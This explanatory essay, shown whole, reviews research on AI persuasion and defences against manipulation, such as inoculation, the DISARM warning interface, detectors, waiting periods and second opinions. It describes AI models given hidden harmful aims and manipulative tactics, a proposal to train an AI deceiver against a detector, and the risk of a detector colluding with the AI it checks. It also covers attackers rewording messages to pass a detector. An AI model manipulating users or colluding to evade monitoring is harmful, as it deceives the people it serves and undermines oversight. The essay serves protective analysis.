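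A change in trust is less final, but it raises the odds of every later attempt. Suppose a message works 1% of the time while Ruth distrusts the adviser and 20% of the time once she trusts him. His chance of at least one success in the next ten messages rises from 10% to 89%. She is also less likely to discover the manipulation, because she now asks him whether his advice is sound. The weakest-link picture therefore fits irreversible acts and changes in trust much better than it fits changes of opinion.

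### How long persuasion lasts

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI persuasion can last. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. In the first experiment, their belief fell 16.8 points more on a 0 to 100 scale than that of people who talked to the AI about something else. Their belief did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and follow-ups ten days and two months later.

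The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about this study after the researchers found inconsistencies in the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset, according to a notice by Meagan Phelan for the journal's publisher. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained after two months.

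*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports new experiments that reproduced the immediate effect. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not weaken the effect much, but instructing the AI to argue without facts did. The experiments mainly measured belief straight after the conversation, so they add little evidence about how long the change lasts.

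Changes in opinions about policy have faded faster. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, they asked 2,782 participants from the 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations.

| What the persuader tried to change | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
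|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (AI) | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Opinion on a policy (AI, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Opinion on a policy (AI, 2026) | 10 months (median) | 14% |
| Opinion on a policy (human persuaders, 2026) | 10 months (median) | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The 14% is what remained after a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9. The margin of error puts the second figure between 0.4 and 3.3 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 25%.

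The figures for policy opinions don't fit a constant rate of fading. If 40% remained after each month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten. Perhaps much of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly, although the two studies used different models and issues.

It is also unclear why beliefs about conspiracies lasted better. One possible reason is that people keep hearing both sides of a political argument, while someone who has dropped a false theory may seldom meet good new evidence for it. If so, the conspiracy study is a poor guide to how long people would believe a manipulator's false claims. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI in that study as true, whereas later evidence could contradict a manipulator's claims. If Ruth believed in a bad fund, for example, its quarterly statements could show her that she was wrong.

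Two other studies followed people for about two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI made people more intellectually humble, or readier to accept that they might be wrong. In data from 400 people, the effect was just as large after 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is closer to Wei Dai's concern about changes in what people value, but only 47 people completed its follow-up after 14–16 days. A two-week follow-up can rule out a change that disappears within a day, but it can't show whether the change lasts for months.

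All these figures are averages, so they may not describe what happens to a single target. If 14% of an effect remains, everyone may have kept a seventh of the change, or one person in seven may have kept all of it and the rest none. In the second case, a persuader who needs one lasting convert would do much better than the average suggests.

### The opinion fades but the money is gone

The effects of an act can last after the persuasion that led to it has worn off, as one of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues shows. Participants talked with an AI or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Those who talked with the AI gave about 21p more than a control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again. Neither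 kind of conversation had a detectable effect on the second choice, but the first donations had already been made.

A large change of opinion is also not a reliable sign that someone will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how well different approaches changed attitudes and how well they changed behaviour. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to act, for example by signing a petition. The adviser could therefore persuade Ruth that the fund is good and still get no money, or get her money while barely changing her opinion. Noticing that she still has doubts gives her only limited protection.

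### Does one changed belief change others?

A single success would matter more if it led to changes in the target's other beliefs. Once Ruth believed that bank savings were losing value, she might revise her views on risk, pensions and financial advisers without further effort from him. Political scientists call this dynamic constraint, meaning that a change in one opinion produces changes in related ones. They distinguish it from static constraint, which means only that someone who holds one opinion tends to hold certain others.

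Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested this with newspaper opinion pieces. The participants were two samples of the public and 2,181 members of an elite, such as congressional staff and journalists. Each person read either no article or one of four, which criticised government involvement in railways, taxes, veterans' health care or finance. Everyone then answered questions on all four subjects. If an article had made people doubt government in general, it should also have changed their opinions on the three subjects it didn't cover.

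The articles changed opinions on their own subjects by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations on average, depending on the sample. On other subjects, the average effect was never more than about 0.02 in either direction. Only nine of the 144 effects on other subjects were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven, and none were significant after correcting for the number of tests. Follow-ups after ten days and a month found no delayed spread. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)* later corrected the average effect on other subjects from 1.4% of the direct effect to −1.7%, which is still indistinguishable from zero.

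Closer links between the subjects made little difference. In another experiment, mentioning employers' religious convictions made people more willing to let employers refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, but no more willing to excuse officials with religious objections to issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples.

In some studies, though, persuasion on one topic spread to others. Coppock and Green mention a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. In the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, people talked about one conspiracy theory, but their average belief in a list of 15 others fell by about 3 points, and was still about 2.5 points lower two months later. This might be because the conversations changed something these beliefs share, such as how far people trust official explanations, rather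 than because one belief corrected another.

Other researchers treat a person's beliefs as a network, in which each belief can affect those it is connected to. Brandt and Sleegers (2021), in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, argue that such a model can include both these connections and outside influences. A simple calculation, not taken from their work, shows how connections can both pull a changed belief back towards its earlier state and pass the change on to other beliefs.

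In a simple example, a saver holds three connected beliefs: that the fund is safe, that banks are a bad place for savings, and that high returns need not mean high risk. The adviser raises the first by 12 points. Each week, every belief then moves a quarter of the way towards the average of the other two. Eventually, all three end up 4 points higher. The first belief has lost two-thirds of its gain, and the other two have risen even though the adviser never mentioned them.

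The result depends on what holds the other beliefs in place. If Ruth's sister and her newspaper keep the other two beliefs where they were, those beliefs bring the first all the way back to where it started. If the connections between the beliefs have no effect, the first stays 12 points higher and the others don't change. Coppock and Green's results are closer to this last case, since the opinion pieces still had some effect on their own subjects after a month but none on the others. That limits what the adviser gains from one success, because he has to change each belief separately. It also weakens one of Ruth's defences, because she could come to believe that the fund is safe without noticing that this conflicts with what she knows about high returns.

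It may be possible to predict where a change will spread. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt used networks to make predictions for two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. The Niskanen Center interview *How we connect our political beliefs* summarises Brandt's work as finding that the connections in a person's own mind predict changes of opinion better than which beliefs usually go together in society. An adviser who knew how Ruth connected her beliefs might choose a better one to attack. But *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* cites the same experiments, along with Coppock and Green's, as evidence that dynamic constraint is weak. It suggests that people may not be able to work out what one new belief implies for all their others.

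A persuader can help people bring their views into line with one another. When Coppock and Green induced people to be more consistent, those who favoured smaller government came to favour slightly less spending. The adviser could ask Ruth why she still keeps £40,000 in a bank if she agrees that banks are a bad place for savings. But that takes another message, which gives her another chance to become suspicious.

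### When small successes add up

The opposite of a decisive success is a long series of small ones. Suppose one of the adviser's messages raises Ruth's opinion of the fund by 4 points, and half of whatever remains fades each month. The shift is 2 points after one month, 1 point after two and less than 0.1 after six. If he repeats the message every month with the same effect, her opinion just after each one is 4 points above its starting level, then 6, 7 and 7.5, and it settles at 8. In general, if each message adds s points and a share r remains when the next one arrives, the total settles at

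s / (1 − r).

Here that is 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8 points just after each message, falling to 4 just before the next.

A temporary rise in opinion is enough if it leads to an act that can't be undone. If Ruth would make the transfer once her opinion had risen by 7 points, one message would not be enough, but three monthly messages would. If she needed a rise of 10 points, monthly messages would never be enough. With two messages a month, the total rise would settle at nearly 14 points, and the fourth message would take it past 10.

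Frequent messages have a drawback, because they give her suspicion less time to fade. If each monthly message had four-fifths of the effect of the one before, the total would peak at 5.2 points after the second message and then decline. The adviser has to write often enough to keep her opinion from slipping back, but not so often that she stops listening.

The part of each shift that fades slowly could matter more. If 14% of each 4-point shift never faded and the rest halved every month, her opinion would be up by 13.6 points instead of 8 after a year of monthly messages, and 6.7 of those points would remain even if he never wrote again. Nobody knows whether real effects add up like this. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they measured.

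The danger a persuader poses depends on whether he needs a steady change of opinion or a single success. Suppose an adviser sends Ruth a monthly message that raises her opinion by 4 points when it works, but it works only 5% of the time. The average total effect settles at just 0.4 points, so he is almost harmless if he needs a steady change. Yet over five years there is a 95% chance that at least one message works, so he is almost certain to succeed if he needs only one.

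### Money, votes and continuing wishes

When the adviser wants a transfer of money, one success gives him everything he wanted, and Ruth can undo it only while the transfer is reversible. Suppose she can cancel within two weeks, and on average she talks once a week to someone who would see through the scheme and persuade her to cancel. If those conversations happen at random, there is a 14% chance that none takes place in time. The adviser's chance of getting and keeping the money then falls from 64%, the figure for twenty independent levers, to about 9%. If she can't cancel, it stays at 64%, however quickly she regrets the decision.

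A cast vote is also irreversible, but manipulating one voter gains the attacker only one vote. To overturn a majority of 10,000, the attacker has to make just over 5,000 people switch sides, so average persuasiveness matters more than finding one person's weakness. The exception is a small, evenly divided body, such as a committee of nine in which the target has the deciding vote because the other eight members have split four to four.

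The effect of manipulation also depends on how soon people vote. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it straight after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human persuader. Those changes would affect a vote held that evening, but most of the effect would have faded before a vote ten months later. Voters can correct a mistake at the next election, but they may not be able to reverse everything the winners did in between.

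In the third case, an AI system acts on a person's continuing wishes. Suppose Ruth has an AI system that manages her savings, and the adviser persuades her one evening to have it move £500 a week into his fund. If the system treats this as a standing instruction, it will move all £40,000 in 80 weeks, even if her enthusiasm lasted only a few days. If it asks her again after a month and she has lost interest, he gets about £2,200. How much she loses therefore depends on how often the system checks that she still agrees.

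Those chances protect her much less if he has changed whom she trusts, because she may ask him what to answer. They may not protect her at all if he has changed what she values, since she would sincerely confirm the new instruction every month. Christiano's description of openness to persuasion as a weakness applies most directly here. The more the system can do for her, the more an attacker gains by changing her wishes, without having to break into the system.

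The system could instead try to follow what Ruth would want after careful reflection. It would have to infer that partly from what she says now, after the adviser has influenced her. A record of her wishes from before she met him would help, but it would not show whether he had manipulated her or she had changed her mind for good reasons.

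## Can training, tools or other people protect against every lever?

Once the adviser has changed whom Ruth trusts or what she wants, she may no longer want protection, so a defence helps most if it is in place before then. She could take a course on manipulation, install a program that checks his messages, or arrange not to make large transfers alone. How much each would help depends on how many levers it covers, whether it still works when her judgement has failed, and how many true claims and honest offers it makes her reject.

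Partial protection against every lever can help more than full protection against a few. If the adviser tries twenty independent levers on Ruth, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%. A course that made her immune to six of them would reduce that to 51%, while one that halved the success rate of all twenty would reduce it to 40%, about the same as immunity to ten.

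### Practising on weak versions

Inoculation trains people to resist manipulation by warning them that someone will try to mislead them, then showing them a weak version of the attack together with its refutation. McGuire proposed the idea, which is named after vaccination. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the average benefit of inoculation and similar warnings at roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. With a benefit of 0.4, the average inoculated person would resist better than about 65% of people without the training.

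People inoculated against some arguments on a topic also resist others that the training never mentioned, and the protection can spread to related topics. In an experiment with 120 young adults, a message that prepared them for pressure to have unprotected sex also helped them resist pressure to binge drink. Their attitudes to the two were already correlated, at about 0.53. In another experiment, 118 people read an inoculation message on one topic and then faced attacks on their attitudes to three related ones. They changed their minds less than uninoculated people on two of the three, mainly because they argued back more.

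Arguing back could help Ruth against many misleading arguments, but flattery and guilt may not give her a claim to rebut. So if a defence learned on one topic also works on another, that is weak evidence that it will work against a different lever. In the advertising experiments described earlier, people who had learned to spot one deceptive tactic overlooked a second one in the same advertisement.

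Some newer training teaches techniques instead of topics. The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free online game that Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden evaluated and described as a "broad-spectrum vaccine against misinformation". Players gain followers by spreading misinformation with six techniques: discrediting opponents, emotional language, polarising groups, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Ruth's adviser might impersonate an expert or play on her emotions, but he is unlikely to troll her. The list also leaves out flattery and false deadlines.

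### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Someone who rejects more manipulative messages after training may have become better at telling true from false, or honest from manipulative, which is called discrimination. They may instead have become more likely to reject all messages, which is a change in bias, the general tendency to reject or accept everything. The table uses invented figures for 100 messages, 20 manipulative and 80 honest.

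| | Manipulative messages rejected | Honest messages rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 68 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 16 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 54 |
| After training that improves discrimination | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 72 |

A researcher who counted only the manipulative messages would conclude that the two kinds of training worked equally well. But the first would protect Ruth from four manipulative messages while making her reject 18 more honest ones. That could still be worthwhile if each of the four might cost her £40,000, but not when she is reading the news.

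In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) measure discrimination separately from bias. People rate how reliable each headline seems, from 1 to 7. A person's score is, in effect, the chance that they rate a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Someone who becomes more suspicious and lowers every rating by a point keeps the same score, as long as none of their ratings was already 1.

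By this measure, the evidence for *Bad News* is weak. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had earlier reanalysed all the available data on the game. In all but two cases, it made players more inclined to call headlines false without improving their discrimination. One exception was the game's first evaluation, with about 14,000 players, but the researchers had taken the true headlines from well-known news and invented the false ones. The other was a study of 1,002 people in India, in which discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. However, that study used one set of headlines for everyone before the game and another for everyone after it, so the second set may have been easier to judge.

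Seabrooke and colleagues tested this explanation with 150 people of Indian nationality, switching the order of the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. The test headlines used only techniques that the game teaches, so even a good result would not have shown that the training carries over to new techniques. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* also found more suspicion and little if any gain in discrimination. It adds that players may only have changed how they used the rating scale, without finding the messages less convincing.

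Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in the largest analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall.

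Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, regards this pooled analysis of 33 studies as strong evidence, but points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If the false items had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, people could learn to recognise those signs without getting better at spotting real misinformation. Pooling the studies would not remove a flaw that they all shared. Stafford also notes that an independent team found that inoculation made people more suspicious but no better at telling true items from false ones. He is still more inclined than before to think that inoculation works.

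Feedback may help. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment with 2,558 people in which the game alone increased suspicion by 0.35 standard deviations and did not improve discrimination. When players also did exercises with feedback, suspicion rose by only 0.16 and discrimination improved by 0.06. Similarly, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people became warier of a bad adviser only when they learned which answers were wrong.

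Training that helps people recognise some false claims may not help them recognise others. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people trained to judge accuracy became slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action, but no better at recognising false statements in favour of taking it. This exploratory result may mean that they learned which side to distrust more than how to check a claim.

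### Warnings during the conversation

Ruth would have to remember her training when the adviser wrote to her, perhaps months later. DISARM, the chat interface that Smith and colleagues built, warns users during the conversation instead. They tested it on 488 American adults who asked an AI model for advice. Each chose from a short list of the topics they had the weakest opinions about. The AI had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions, and could use any of 17 manipulative tactics. Each participant sent it seven to ten messages, and about half had DISARM.

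After the AI's third reply, these participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the tag highlighted the phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect them and described the hidden aim it might serve.

Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the hidden aim on a 0-to-100 scale. With it, they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. But individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.0 points without DISARM and 22.6 with it. If the changes followed a bell curve, DISARM reduced the share of people who moved at least 15 points towards the aim from about 50% to 30%. Some of that movement was probably random, but a persuader who needs to persuade Ruth only once cares more about her chance of being in that 30%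 than about the average.

People with DISARM trusted the AI's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, against 5.0) and were less inclined to act on its advice (3.2 against 4.2). Even so, 40% of their messages showed no resistance. Fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives, and people disputed its claims about six times as often.

The timing of the warnings may have mattered. At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone what the AI's hidden aim had been. People who learned this only then were still more inclined to follow its advice than people who had seen the warnings during the conversation (3.6 against 2.8).

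### What DISARM knew

The warnings in DISARM's interface came from a plan that the AI made before writing each reply, so DISARM did not have to detect anything. Each plan contained at most one tactic and one hidden aim. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to measure the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector.

Two of them had also labelled 100 replies independently from the text alone. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model did the same task, and its agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. Ruth's adviser will not hand over his plans, so the 78% is best read as what nearly perfect information could achieve in one short conversation.

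The AI also did not try to get around the warnings. It stopped using a tactic after three uses and backed off when people resisted, but the same AI talked to both groups, and Smith and colleagues did not train it to evade DISARM. An attacker who adapted might drop the 17 tactics and mislead Ruth by choosing which true facts to mention.

The experiment also didn't include an honest AI, so the results can't show whether the tags helped people tell bad advice from good or just made them more likely to reject any advice. DISARM may have made people more suspicious of AI in general. After the experiment, people who had used it were less likely to think that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests at heart (4.2 out of 7, down from 4.6), while the other group's opinion hardly changed.

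Simpler labels seem to do much less. In several studies, labelling a persuasive text as written by AI made little difference. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, even telling people that an AI would try to change their minds did not weaken its effect much. Neither warning gives people much reason to doubt any particular claim, whereas DISARM pointed to a phrase and a motive. The comparison is rough, because the other studies relied largely on ordinary arguments that people had less reason to reject.

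Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest gave biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. If the adviser told Ruth about his commission, she might feel that refusing would be like calling him a cheat. Smith and colleagues also worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator they should leave.

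### Training a detector against a deceiver

To protect Ruth in practice, a program would have to recognise manipulation from the messages themselves. A 2023 proposal would train such a detector against an AI deceiver that practises persuading people of both true and false claims. A second AI identifies the techniques the deceiver relies on when the claims are false, and describes each one clearly enough for a person to check whether a message uses it. The detector learns to flag those techniques. The deceiver then tries again on people who have the detector's help, so it has to find new techniques, which the detector also learns.

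AI companies would keep the deceiver locked away and use the detector to check the models they released. The detector could also learn signs of honesty, because some ways of arguing work much better for true claims than for false ones. An honest persuader would then have a reason to use these ways of arguing, which might reduce the number of true claims that people wrongly reject.

The method involves deceiving people, and researchers can't try the most damaging levers on them. Using simulated people would avoid the harm, but they might fall for different things than real people do. A commenter on the proposal objected that any powerful techniques it found would be useful to criminals, advertisers and autocrats. The commenter compared the research to making viruses more dangerous to study them, and doubted that teaching people to resist a technique would be easier than teaching others to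 use it.

The detector also learns only the techniques that its own deceiver found, and another AI may find different ones. The proposal would repeat the process with each new generation of AI models, so that the detector learns new techniques before the public encounters them.

A detector that anyone can use also lets attackers test their messages before sending them. Suppose it catches each manipulative variant independently 90% of the time. If the adviser runs 20 variants through his own copy, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through, and Ruth never sees the ones it caught. But if the detector recognised the lever behind all 20, rewording would not help him.

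Someone also has to check the detector. If it looks for techniques that people understand, they can check a sample of its decisions. The proposal also discusses adding detectors that rely on patterns only an AI can recognise. These might catch more manipulation, but nobody could check their reasoning in a new situation. A very capable detector might even collude with the AI it was supposed to check, so the proposal suggests using simpler detectors alongside it.

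Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If one message in a hundred is manipulative, and the detector flags 90% of manipulative messages and 5% of honest ones, about 85% of its alarms are false. Ruth may soon learn to ignore the detector.

### Waiting, and asking someone else

A compulsory waiting period protects against every lever that depends on Ruth acting quickly, even when she is flattered, tired or frightened. British banks, for example, can hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

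Waiting alone may not change Ruth's mind. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a change in opinion remained after a month. If it faded at a steady rate, over 90% would remain after three days. The fading may be faster at first, and the experiments didn't ask anyone to make a decision after waiting, but the figures are another reason for Ruth to spend the time looking something up or asking someone. If the adviser keeps writing to her during the three days, the delay also gives him more chances to stop her from having second thoughts.

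A second decision-maker can supply a defence that Ruth lacks. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the group about a quarter as often. These experiments tested only one lever, group pressure, and the ally was always right.

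Suppose an adviser has a 64% chance of persuading Ruth to make a bad investment, and Ruth would accept a good one 60% of the time. Her bank will make a large transfer only if her sister agrees, and her sister would turn down 70% of bad investments and 20% of good ones. The adviser's chance of getting the money then falls to 19%, and the chance of a good investment being accepted falls to 48%. Any veto makes people reject more offers, both good and bad. It helps them tell the two apart only if the second person turns down bad offers more often than good ones.

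Her sister's judgement also has to be independent of Ruth's. If her sister hears about the fund only from Ruth, who enthusiastically repeats the adviser's figures, Ruth would be deceiving her on his behalf. Her sister might then turn down only 20% of bad investments, and the adviser's chance of success would be 51%.

### When the second opinion comes from a similar AI

Ruth might ask an AI assistant instead of her sister. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 true-or-false questions about money for her and gets 900 right. Her assistant checks every answer and also judges 90% of them correctly. The table compares how much this checking helps if the assistant's errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, and if it shares most of them because both run on similar models.

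| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's wrong answers that the assistant catches | 90 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| Chatbot's right answers that the assistant disputes | 90 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| Chance that an answer is wrong when both agree on it | 1.2% | 7.7% |

The assistant is right 90% of the time in both columns. Before she asked the assistant, each of the chatbot's answers had a 10% chance of being wrong. If the assistant's errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, its agreement reduces that chance to about 1%. If the assistant shares 73 of the chatbot's 100 errors, its agreement reduces the chance only slightly.

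An assistant that was right only 80% of the time, but whose errors were unrelated, would catch 80 of the 100 wrong answers. It would also dispute 180 right ones, so Ruth would have more to look up.

A chatbot that lies deliberately can do more damage. If the company behind it has the same model Ruth's assistant uses, the company can test lies on that model and have the chatbot send only the ones the model accepts. The assistant's 90% accuracy on ordinary questions is then almost no guide to how it will perform on those lies.

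Sharing information causes a similar problem, even when the two models are quite different. Suppose that the assistant recognises a bad fund 90% of the time when it can see independent records, but only 10% of the time when it sees only the adviser's documents. If Ruth gives it only his documents in two cases out of three, it recognises a bad fund 37% of the time. She could improve on that with the same assistant by having it look up the fund in the financial regulator's register instead of following the link in his email.
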